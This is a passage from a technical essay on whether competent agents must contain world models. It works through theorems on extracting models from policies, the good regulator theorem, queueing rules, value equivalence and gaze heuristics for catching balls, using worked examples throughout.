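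The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy with a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. For example, if the best possible policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must reach it at least 60% of the time.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

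When a goal offers alternatives, the agent's choice between them carries information. If a very competent robot goes to look for the engineer, the repair was probably no more likely to work. The proof uses a series of these choices to measure P, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′:

1. Pick some other action b, which will serve only as a signal.
2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can take a immediately and then make m trials of action a in state s, with s′ following **at most** k times. Or it can take b immediately and then make the same m trials, with s′ following **more than** k times.
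3. Note the agent's first action, which commits it to one alternative.
4. Start with k = 0 and raise it until the agent switches from b to a. The estimate of P is the value of k at the switch, divided by m.

The agent has no deadline and can always return to s, so its chance of success depends only on the outcomes of the m trials. The number of times s′ follows has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. A perfect agent switches at the median of this distribution, which is close to mP.

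Suppose the maze floor is slippery, and a move north from one cell works 70% of the time. In ten trials, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than six" when k = 6 and on "at most seven" when k = 7. It switches at k = 7, so the estimated success rate is 7/10 = 0.7.

A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative if that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch as early as k = 6, since 35% is more than half of 65%, or as late as k = 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

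### How accurate the recovered model is

The theorem guarantees that the error in each estimated probability is no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with m trials has depth 2m + 1, so n = 51 corresponds to 25 trials. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Raising δ to 0.5 increases this bound to only about 0.14. Even an agent with δ = 0.99 would reveal P to within 0.1, but only if it maintained that failure rate on goals of depth 5,001.

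The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the permitted error is 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. But the bound is zero when P is 0 or 1, so in an ordinary maze, where each move either always works or always fails, the procedure would recover each wall exactly.

### The experiment

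Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the extraction procedure, which has weaker guarantees, on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, retraining them ten times for each length.

Every agent failed some goals completely, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for it. The extraction still worked well. The average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n was now the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. This is the same rate as in the theorem, but with average instead of worst-case performance.

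The amount of training mattered more than the depth of the goals. Deeper goals can measure more finely what an agent has learned, but they can't correct its mistakes. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

The agents in this experiment all learned an explicit model and planned with it. The extraction program used only their choices, so the results are good evidence that the procedure works on imperfect agents. The claim that agents trained without a model also acquire one depends on the proof, because the experiment included no such agents.

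### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem in the paper concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Even an optimal myopic policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. To act optimally, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired outcome. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The agent's choices can reveal that action a is at least as likely as action b to reach a certain state, but not how likely either action is to succeed.

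Suppose an agent in the maze only has to step into a named neighbouring cell on its next move. "Move towards it" is an optimal rule in every maze, because if a wall is in the way, no other move would succeed either. The rule therefore contains no information about the walls. If the agent instead has to reach the neighbouring cell *eventually*, its first step reveals whether a wall is in the way, as in the all-destinations table.

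### Random choices, hidden states and uneven competence

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

For a randomized agent, the proof requires δ to be below one half. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a fair coin at every choice between alternatives and reveal nothing about the environment, because it would still have at least half the best possible chance of success. Below that limit, the error bound shrinks at the same rate as before but is larger. With 25 trials, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

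The result for hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to s and make all its trials, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice. The goals also have to refer to the true states, so the agent could achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent to which everything looked alike could be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

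Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most k successes in 25 trials" is a long list of alternatives, one for each acceptable order of successes and failures, out of 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible orders. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, such as three successes in a row or a single failure. If a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to four successes in a row, then the probability of success, P, satisfies P³ ≥ 1 − P and P⁴ ≤ 1 − P, so P is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

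*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also covers randomized agents and hidden states, but requires good performance only on average over a distribution of tasks. The proof treats predictions as two-way bets. An agent with a low average shortfall can't often choose the side with clearly worse odds, so its choices must reflect those odds. The requirement of good average performance is closer to the conditions of the 2025 experiment, in which the agents did well on average but failed some goals completely.

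Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent has a single failure rate for all goals. Suppose an agent chooses its actions using only the current state and goal, and its chance of achieving one goal is 95% of the best possible. A longer goal could require achieving the first one 14 times, returning to the start each time. The agent's chance of success would then be at most 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of the best possible, so it would no longer satisfy δ = 0.5. With enough repetitions, any imperfect agent of this type would exceed any failure limit below 1.

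This is a serious objection to the theorem as stated, but less so to its proof, which uses only a small set of goals for each transition. Lu and colleagues use this to certify transitions one at a time, with goals that require exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes. With 25 trials and no failures, this reduces the error bound from 0.1 to about 0.02. However, checking whether the agent is competent on a transition requires the true probability or a good estimate of it.

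They tested this in a 625-cell maze, with an agent that explored at random and planned with what it learned. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reached both by nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model under which its behaviour looks competent. For the cancellation argument, this means that an agent with uneven abilities may reveal only parts of its environment. If a searcher stores an accurate model of the rest, that knowledge may be unused.

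### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, which has more than 1,700 citations according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. If the paper proved what its title suggests, it would support the cancellation argument even for policies with a single goal.

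Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes something much weaker. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. They call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

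A regulator that takes the same action in every state meets this definition, as Richens and colleagues point out, although it contains no information about the system. In the proof, the regulator also sees the state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness, not that it has a short description. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome good, since a heating system that kept a house at exactly 5 °C all winter would score perfectly.

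John Wentworth's post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the theorem by changing the regulator's task. The regulator first sees some data about the system and stores a summary of it. It then learns which "game" it is playing, meaning what it has to achieve, and must choose the best action using only the summary and this new information. The summary must also contain as little information as possible.

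An agent in the maze might explore, write itself a note, forget everything else, and only then receive a destination. If the destination is always the exit, the note could be the one-exit table. If the destination could be any cell, the note has to distinguish any two mazes that require different first steps toward at least one destination.

Wentworth's general condition is that whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about the system, at least one possible game has a different best action under each. So the summary must distinguish them, or the regulator would sometimes choose the wrong action. Distinguishing sets of data that justify the same beliefs would waste space. The smallest sufficient summary therefore encodes exactly the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the data. If the state includes the layout of the walls,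 this summary amounts to a world model.

The repair also explains why having many goals matters. An agent that doesn't yet know which goal it will get has to keep the facts that any possible goal might require. But the theorem measures information, not length. The map and the all-destinations table contain the same information about the walls, although the table is far longer.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They replace the good regulator theorem with one about how an observer can interpret a successful regulator. This result has less bearing on description length, because an observer's interpretation need not add anything to the regulator's own program.

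### What follows for description length

Richens and colleagues' extraction program is short and, apart from the policy, needs only the lists of states and actions and the number of trials. Running it for every transition produces a complete approximate model. If M is this model, K(M|π) is close to zero, and the condition for cancellation holds even for a program made entirely of heuristics. The two-alternative goals make the extraction fast, so the conclusion doesn't depend on unlimited computing time.

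However, the theorem requires both the searcher and the heuristic policy to contain only an approximate model. Knowing a probability to within 0.1 narrows it to about one-fifth of the range from 0 to 1, which gives about 2.3 bits. Under the original bound, each further bit requires half the error and therefore roughly four times the depth. A searcher that stored every probability to 16 bits could hold more than 13 bits per transition that the theorem doesn't require of a heuristic policy. Rounding could remove most of them, but only if the precision required by the searcher's goals were known in advance.

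Richens and colleagues are also explicit that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. A policy can pass their test without planning. For each transition, it could store the value of k at which to switch from b to a. Given one of the test goals, it would compare the k in the goal with the stored value, take the corresponding first action, and then wander at random, taking action a whenever it came to s. This policy is heuristic because it never predicts or compares outcomes. With 25 trials, each stored value takes about 4.7 bits, and the list of values is a table of transition probabilities in another notation. A searcher would need to store much the same list, so the storage for the model would cancel almost exactly in a comparison of the two.

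Other heuristic policies, such as the all-destinations table, are much longer than a searcher with the same behaviour. The theorem sets only a minimum on what a competent policy must contain. In the chain rule, it limits K(M|π) but not s, the extra length of the heuristic program.

A wider range of goals makes tables impractical. In the 20 by 20 maze, goals of the form "reach any one of these cells" number about 2⁴⁰⁰, one for each set of cells, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No agent could store a separate answer for each, so a policy that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something much smaller than a table. That could be a map and a search procedure, but the theorem doesn't rule out a compact set of rules that produces the same answers.

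## Policies for one goal can omit most of the environment

An agent with only one goal can get by with far fewer facts. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how many bits an observer who initially knows nothing about how the environment behaves would learn about it from the best policy for a single goal. In the environments they considered, this was a tiny fraction of the information in a world model.

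### What one optimal policy reveals

The environment has n states and m actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The result holds whether reward is added up over a fixed number of steps, added up over an endless run in which later rewards count for less, or averaged over the long run. The reward function can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't give every state the same number.

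In an environment with n states and m actions, a deterministic policy without memory assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ such policies. Harwood and colleagues proved that an observer who initially treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment by learning which policy is optimal.

The main step is to show that each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Take two policies that agree everywhere except in one state, where the first takes action a and the second takes action b. For any environment in which the first policy is optimal, we can construct another by swapping the effects of a and b in that state. The second policy produces the same movements in the new environment as the first did in the original. Each rival policy in the new environment likewise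 performs only as well as its counterpart did in the original, so the second policy is optimal in the new environment.

Swapping again restores the original environment, so the swap pairs environments one to one. It only exchanges some of the numbers that describe an environment, so it preserves volume, and the two policies are therefore optimal in equally large sets of environments. If two policies differ in several states, we swap the actions in each of those states.

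Ties could make this count wrong, because some environments have several optimal policies. The difference in reward between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because we can build an environment where one policy moves straight to the best state and the other scatters at random. The environments with ties therefore take up no volume. Learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the original volume. Each halving is worth one bit, so the policy provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

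A list of n choices among m actions can't hold more information than this, so an optimal policy contains as much information about the environment as a policy of this type can. Every bit in the list reflects the environment, much as the cancellation argument claims, but the small number of bits is a problem for the argument.

### A world without structure

Suppose an environment has 100 states and 4 actions. The optimal policy specifies one action for each state, which takes 2 bits per state, or 200 bits in total. A world model has to give the probability of each of the 100 next states for each of the 400 combinations of state and action. Each set of 100 probabilities sums to 1, so only 99 of them are free, for a total of 39,600 free numbers. At 8 bits each, they take 316,800 bits, nearly 1,600 times as many as the policy.

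Compression narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If 8 bits means rounding to the nearest 1/256, small values are much more common than large ones, because the average probability across 100 possible next states is 0.01. A good code would then use about 2.8 bits per number, or about 111,000 bits in total. The list of actions can hardly ever be compressed, because every possible list is equally likely, as was every possible map of the coin-toss maze.

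The unused model knowledge, K(M|π), is therefore around 111,000 bits. A plain table is more than 500 times shorter than a searcher with the full model, and shorter than a ten-line planning procedure without any model. Storing the probabilities more precisely would lengthen the model but leave the policy at 200 bits. The optimal policy for each additional reward function reveals at most another 200 bits, so an agent would need more than 500 reward functions before its behaviour could reveal the whole model.

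Few real environments are this disorderly. An unstructured environment with as many states as the 20 by 20 maze would have 638,400 free probabilities. The maze's map takes only 760 bits, because a move can only lead to a neighbouring cell and "north" is the same direction in every cell. The map is therefore about the same size as the one-exit table, which takes 800 bits.

Harwood and colleagues show that the exact figure also holds for other starting beliefs that stay the same when the actions in any state are relabeled. A maze would have this symmetry if its four direction buttons were wired at random in each cell. The one-exit table would still take two bits per cell, but the map would also have to record the wiring, which could take up to 4.6 bits per cell. Ordinary buttons lack this symmetry, and n log₂ m is then only an upper limit on what the policy reveals.

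The theorem also assumes an optimal, deterministic policy without memory, an agent that sees the full state, and rewards that depend only on states. It doesn't cover goals that specify a sequence of actions and states, like those Richens and colleagues used. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry. They would also like to prove a version for description length, since their theorem concerns Shannon's average information.

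### Rules that work for any arrival pattern

In some structured environments, a single short rule is optimal however large parts of the environment behave. The best-known examples come from queueing theory.

Suppose jobs arrive over time at one machine, and an agent chooses which to work on. The agent learns each job's length when it arrives, and can interrupt a job and resume it later without losing work. The shortest-remaining-time rule is to always work on the job with the least work left. *A Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time Discipline* (Schrage, 1968) proves that this rule minimizes the mean time from a job's arrival to its completion, whatever the arrival pattern. *A New Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time* (Smith, 1978) gives another proof by comparing the work left in two systems that receive the same arrivals.

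The course handout *Single machine problems* includes an example with eight jobs. The first arrives at time 0 and needs 13 units of work, and the second arrives at time 3 and needs 6. Under the rule, the machine interrupts the first job at time 3, finishes the second at time 9, and then returns to the first. The eight jobs spend an average of 9.25 units of time in the system, compared with 12.75 if the machine handled them in order of arrival.

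An exchange argument explains why the rule works. Suppose a schedule works on one job while another with less work left is waiting. The time it would spend on these two jobs from then on can instead go to the shorter one first, until it is done, and then to the longer one. The shorter job now finishes before either would have, and the longer one finishes when the later of the two would have. This reduces the total delay without affecting any other job. The argument doesn't depend on which jobs arrive later.

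A searcher that simulated the queue would need a description of when jobs arrive and how long they take. Nobody could recover either from the rule, because the rule is the same for every arrival pattern, just as "move towards it" is the optimal one-step rule in every maze. The agent reads the job lengths from the queue while acting, so the rule doesn't need to store them.

The cμ rule applies when some customers are more expensive to keep waiting than others. Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand (1985), in *The cµ Rule Revisited*, proved that it is optimal under the following conditions:

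- One server handles several queues, which have unlimited room, and it can switch to a different customer after each period.
- Each customer waiting in queue i costs cᵢ per period, so costs rise in proportion to the number waiting.
- Each period of service completes a customer from queue i with probability μᵢ, however much service that customer has already had. Service times are independent of one another.

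Customers can arrive in any pattern, although the course note *Control of Stochastic Processes* (2006) states that service times must not depend on it. The rule is to serve the non-empty queue with the highest value of cᵢμᵢ. For example, if c is 6 and μ is 0.2 in queue A, the product is 1.2. If c is 2 and μ is 0.7 in queue B, the product is 1.4, so the server takes customers from B first, even though each customer in A costs three times as much.

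The proof again swaps two customers. Suppose a policy serves a customer from queue j now, although a customer with a higher cμ is waiting in queue i. The policy first serves that waiting customer in some later period. If we swap these two services, the queues are the same under both policies after the later period. New customers arrive at the same times under both policies, and their costs cancel. For each period in between, the swap saves cᵢμᵢ on average and adds only cⱼμⱼ, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

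This policy contains very few facts about the environment. Its behaviour depends only on the priority order of the queues, and ten queues have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so specifying one takes about 22 bits. A simulator would need the ten costs, the ten completion probabilities and a model of the arrivals, which might depend on the time of day or on one another.

Grosof, Scully and Harchol-Balter point out in *SRPT for Multiserver Systems* that the shortest-remaining-time rule is known to be optimal only for a single server. Suppose two machines have two one-hour jobs and one two-hour job. Under the rule, the machines start with both short jobs, so after two hours the long job still has an hour to go. If they start with the long job and one short one, they finish everything in two hours. Without new arrivals, the jobs' total delay is five hours either way. If two more one-hour jobs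 arrive at the two-hour mark, starting with the long job reduces the total delay by an hour, so the best action depends on future arrivals.

The rule also works well with several servers. A longer version of *SRPT for Multiserver Systems* (2018) proves that the rule's mean delay approaches the optimum as the load approaches the servers' capacity. But Saghafian and Veatch write in *A cµ Rule for Two-Tiered Parallel Servers* that most problems of controlling queueing networks have complex optimal policies, in which the best choice changes across curves or surfaces in the space of queue lengths. The queueing rules therefore prove that a competent policy can omit large parts of a simulator, but they don't show that this is common.

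### Planning with a smaller model

A searcher can also use a trimmed model, like the maze map that kept only the passages on routes to the exit. More generally, planning compares the values of actions, so a model that gets this comparison right could lead to the right choices even if it were wrong about almost everything else.

The value of a state under a given policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many planning methods start with rough values and update them repeatedly. Each update adds the immediate reward for an action to the average value of the states it might lead to. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates.

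Suppose an action leads to states with values of 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The average value is 5. A model in which the action always leads to the middle state gives the same average, so it is value equivalent for this value function, even though it wrongly assigns zero probability to the other two states. If the agent's goal changed and the three states had values of 0, 5 and 20, the model would no longer be equivalent, because the true average would be 7 and the model's would still be 5.

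In the unstructured world with 100 states, each value function fixes only one average per state-action pair, or 400 of the model's 39,600 free numbers. As Grimm and colleagues add independent policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent. With 100 independent value functions and policies that cover all four actions, only the true model is left. A searcher that has to plan for enough different purposes therefore needs the full model.

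For a single goal, we can construct a very small model. Each action leads only to the state with the highest optimal value or the one with the lowest, with probabilities chosen so that the average optimal value of the next state is correct. This model needs one number for each state-action pair, or 3,200 bits at 8 bits per number. It predicts the agent's next state very inaccurately, but planning with it produces the optimal policy.

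The saving is large, but the model is still 16 times as long as the 200-bit policy because it stores how good every action is, including the three that the agent won't take, whereas the policy stores only which one is best. Building the model also requires already knowing the optimal values, which the planning was supposed to find, so its 400 numbers are largely results worked out in advance.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring a model to give the correct value for every deterministic policy. This requirement doesn't depend on knowing which policy is best, and planning with any model that meets it yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The requirement is hard to relax because any deterministic policy the model got wrong might be the only optimal one.

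A proper value-equivalent model can still omit features that never affect the reward. If the walls of the maze changed colour every minute, a full model would have to predict the colours, but a value-equivalent model could assign them any behaviour. A heuristic policy doesn't need to store the colours either, so omitting them gives it no advantage over the value-equivalent model.

Experiments suggest that agents that plan with a model benefit from leaving out details of the environment when the model's complexity is limited. In a 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues collected data by taking random actions in small environments, including a grid of four rooms, a game of catch and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They used the same data to train two kinds of model, one to predict the next state and the other to reproduce value updates, and limited the complexity of both. Policies planned with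 the second kind generally performed better, especially under the tightest limits.

The idea also seems to describe some larger systems, such as DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a model it learns. Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's errors about values. They modified the training to follow their theory more closely and got a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

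### How many bits good performance needs

Exact value equivalence is still stricter than most agents need, since they can tolerate small errors. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) uses rate-distortion theory to analyze how much information about the environment an agent needs if it accepts a limited loss of performance. Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, such as making a photograph's file smaller at the expense of some detail.

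The agent starts with beliefs about which environment it might be in, and replaces the true environment M* with a simplified one, M̃. The distortion between them is the square of the largest error that M̃ causes in a value update. For a permitted average distortion D, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest possible I(M*; M̃) with average distortion of at most D,

where I(M*; M̃) is the number of bits that the simplified environment carries about the true one. If D = 0, the two have to be value equivalent. As D grows, R(D) falls, and eventually the simplified environment need not carry any information at all. R(D) also can't rise when the model has fewer policies and value functions to get right.

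An agent that acts optimally in the simplified environment loses at most 2H√D in reward per attempt on average, where D is the distortion, H is the number of steps in each attempt, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. With ten steps and √D = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a maximum reward of 10.

How much the model can omit depends heavily on what it has to get right. For S states and A actions, Arumugam and Van Roy's bound on the information needed to reproduce value updates for all policies is of the order of S²A, about the same as for a full model. If the model only has to get the values of actions under the optimal policy right, the bound falls to the order of SAH, where H is the number of steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, these expressions come to 40,000 and 4,000, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If the states can be sorted into Z groups without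 losing too much accuracy, the bound is of the order of Z²A, however many states there are.

In the unstructured world, a policy can be near-optimal with little or no information about the environment. Suppose 50 of its 100 states have a reward of 1 and the other 50 a reward of 0. Every action leads to a rewarded state with a probability close to one half, typically within about 0.05. An agent that always takes the same action needs no information about the environment and earns about 0.50 per step. Choosing the better of two actions in each state takes 100 bits and earns about 0.53. The optimal policy takes 200 bits and earns about 0.55, so the agent with no information already earns over 90% of the best possible reward. The full model takes 111,000 bits and would not improve on the optimal policy.

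Arumugam and Van Roy give a less extreme example, in which an agent acts in N separate environments at once and the reward in the nth is at most 1/n. They suggest that the agent can perform reasonably well by modelling only a small number of the environments. Whether it can depends on what counts as reasonable, because the maximum reward falls slowly as n increases. If N is 1,000 and every environment gives its maximum reward, the first 100 provide about 69% of the total, but it takes more than 470 to provide 90%.

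*Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a shorter paper by the same researchers, notes that a standard algorithm can compute the best compression when there is a discrete set of simplified environments to choose from. How to do this in large, realistic environments remains an open problem. The theory therefore describes how little an agent could store if it found the best compression, and a trained agent may store much more.

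For that ideal searcher, the cancellation can be complete, as it was with the trimmed map. A planner's actions can't carry more information about the environment than its model does, and we can turn any policy into a model in which the policy's actions look best. So if the two programs only have to reach the same level of performance, the least informative model and the least informative policy carry the same number of bits. Arumugam and Van Roy's models generally need more bits than this minimum because they have to get values approximately right, not just the choice of action.

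Like the trimmed map, the 3,200-bit model would mislead an agent that received a new goal. Trimming may not save storage in an environment with short rules. A list of every chess position's value under optimal play would be far longer than the rules of chess, so an agent that searches does better to keep the full model and compute the values it needs.

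## Heuristics that rely on the world while acting

A machine that always works on the job with the least work left needs no forecast of arrivals, because it can read each job's length from the queue. Many other heuristic policies also save storage because they don't need to contain the facts they respond to, which the agent can sense when it needs them.

### What the wall-follower leaves out

The wall-follower's right-hand rule is the same for every maze, so it contains no information about where a particular maze's walls are. The unused model knowledge, K(M|π), is therefore the entire map, or about 620 bits for a 20 by 20 maze without loops. In the chain rule, this term cancels the length of the world model, K(M), and leaves only the length of the rule.

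The wall-follower is a counterexample to the second step of the cancellation argument, which holds that a policy must store a regularity to respond to it. The wall-follower responds to every wall it meets without storing the maze's layout. Someone who recorded each turn could draw much of the map, but that information would come from the maze, not from the policy.

The agent makes extra moves in exchange for this saving. In a maze without loops, it goes through each of the 399 passages at most once in each direction, so it can take up to 798 moves to find the gap. An agent that starts beside the exit cell may go through nearly the whole maze before leaving, while an agent using the one-exit table would go straight out. The wall-follower would not count as competent if a competent policy had to take the shortest route.

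It also depends on the walls being connected to the outer wall. That condition takes only a few words to state, but only about one in 2¹⁴⁰ of the possible wall placements on this grid gives a maze without loops. The agent doesn't store the condition and can't check it, so whoever chose the rule had to know that the maze was suitable.

### The geometry of catching a ball

Catching a fly ball, one hit high into the air, is another well-known case. A fielder could estimate the ball's position and velocity, predict where it will land and run there. An accurate prediction would have to account for air resistance, wind and spin. The fielder could instead run so that some feature of the ball's apparent motion stays constant.

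The simplest such rule is the gaze heuristic, which *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) quotes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The fielder looks at the ball and adjusts running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. Let y be the ball's height above the fielder's eyes, d its horizontal distance from the fielder, and α the angle of gaze above the horizontal, so that tan α = y/d. If α is constant, d is proportional to y, so both reach zero together and the fielder meets the ball.

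The gaze heuristic works badly while the ball is still rising. If y grows and α stays constant, d must grow too, so the fielder would have to retreat faster than the ball approaches. A rule that Chapman published in 1968 avoids this by letting the angle increase. The fielder runs so that tan α rises at a constant rate c, which means that tan α = ct, where t is the time since the ball was hit. It follows that

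d = y/(ct),

so d again reaches zero when y does. This step uses no fact about the ball's height except that it eventually returns to eye level. Gravity could be stronger or the air thicker, and the rule would still work if the fielder could run fast enough. In *How to Catch a Cricket Ball* (Dienes and McLeod, 1993), the same result appears for any amount of air resistance, with one exception.

The fielder only needs to notice when the rate changes, and doesn't need to know c. The height of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of the fielder is proportional to tan α. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* explains that the ball will pass overhead if the image speeds up and land in front of the fielder if the image slows down. The fielder backs up in the first case and runs forward in the second. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

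Suppose a fielder stands 60 metres from the batter and the ball stays in the air for four seconds, with no air resistance. The values of tan α are:

| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball lands 10 m in front, fielder stands still | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Ball lands 10 m behind, fielder stands still | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| Fielder runs steadily to either landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

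In the last row, the fielder runs at 2.5 metres per second, forwards or backwards, and tan α rises evenly. Without air resistance, tan α always rises evenly if the fielder runs at a constant speed that gets them to the landing point on time. For balls that also move sideways, a fielder can follow a second rule and keep the compass direction to the ball constant.

### Experiments on human catchers

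McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of tan α at zero. This fits the rule, but a fielder who predicted the landing point and ran there steadily would produce much the same pattern.

To distinguish between the explanations, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Eight men and four women, all experienced ball players (Los Angeles Times, 2010), wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a room about 12 metres square (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010). Their movements matched optical acceleration cancellation, not trajectory prediction or a third theory, in which fielders run so that the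 ball's image moves in a straight line.

A more recent experiment supports prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, raised or lowered gravity and the size of a virtual football by 10%. Eleven participants gave usable data from about 900 trials each. The ball started 40 metres away, flew for about three and a half seconds and came down three metres from the participant's starting position. It disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye level.

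Gravity changed people's paths in a way that a simulated fielder using the optical rules couldn't reproduce, even with extra adjustable parameters. A simulated fielder that continually predicted the landing point fit better. It based its predictions on the ball's apparent size and motion, together with values for gravity and the ball's real size, and explained 98% of the variation in sideways speed, compared with 94% for the optical rules.

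In the best fit, the gravity value was a weighted average of Earth's gravity (19%) and the simulation's gravity (81%). Participants therefore seemed to get most of the information they needed from the ball's motion. When they timed the ball's return after it had disappeared, the weight on Earth's gravity was closer to 50%, which suggests that they then relied more on stored knowledge.

The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because Aguado and López-Moliner's model and the optical rules predict almost the same paths under normal gravity. Both explanations also require very little stored information about the environment. Gravity and a ball's size are two numbers, which would take 16 bits at 8 bits each, and the fielder sees the rest.

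McLeod, Reed and Dienes note that the optical rule explains how fast fielders run but not why they choose one path out of the many that would work. The rule also doesn't indicate whether a ball is within reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) conclude in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people judge this in some other way.

### When planning produces the same behaviour

Belousov and colleagues built a simulated catcher that plans by model predictive control. Its world model includes the ball's flight, its own running ability and how its view of the ball worsens away from the centre of its gaze. It tries to finish close to the ball while limiting its effort and uncertainty.

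One test was based on an earlier experiment in which the ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and a person started about six metres from the landing point. Even with all the distances doubled, the simulated catcher kept its eyes on the ball, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose almost linearly, and the direction to the ball stayed constant to within five degrees. Nobody had programmed these rules into it. In this situation, a planner with a detailed model behaves much like a heuristic policy without one, so it doesn't use most of the knowledge in its model.

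The planner stopped matching optical acceleration cancellation when the ball flew over the catcher's head and running backwards was too slow. It turned away, sprinted towards the predicted landing point and then looked back. That heuristic can't produce this behaviour, because it requires watching the ball throughout. With slow reactions and reliable predictions, the catcher ran straight to the landing point, but with unreliable predictions it turned to check on the ball several times. A policy that had to handle all these cases would need facts about the ball's flight that the heuristic omits.

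*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) reaches a similar result by deriving the exact optimal paths for chasing a target under different penalties. If only the final position matters, it is best to head straight for the target's predicted location. Adding a penalty for being far from the target along the way makes it better to move towards where the target is now.

In *No free lunch in ball catching*, Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) tested the assumptions behind each approach by comparing simulated optical rules with controllers that predicted the landing point. The two-dimensional simulations used 42 combinations of ball speed and starting distance. Without disturbances, the predictive controllers and all but one of the optical ones finished almost exactly where the ball landed. The exception used a fixed value of c for every throw.

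The predictive controllers made large errors when their models had the wrong value for air resistance, but the optical rules still worked well. Under heavy random noise, the predictive controllers did better, because a controller can use its model to judge which observations are plausible, while the optical rules can only average recent ones. The rule that measured acceleration directly did badly even with a little noise, because estimating acceleration from successive images magnifies small errors. Versions that compared smoothed speeds did better.

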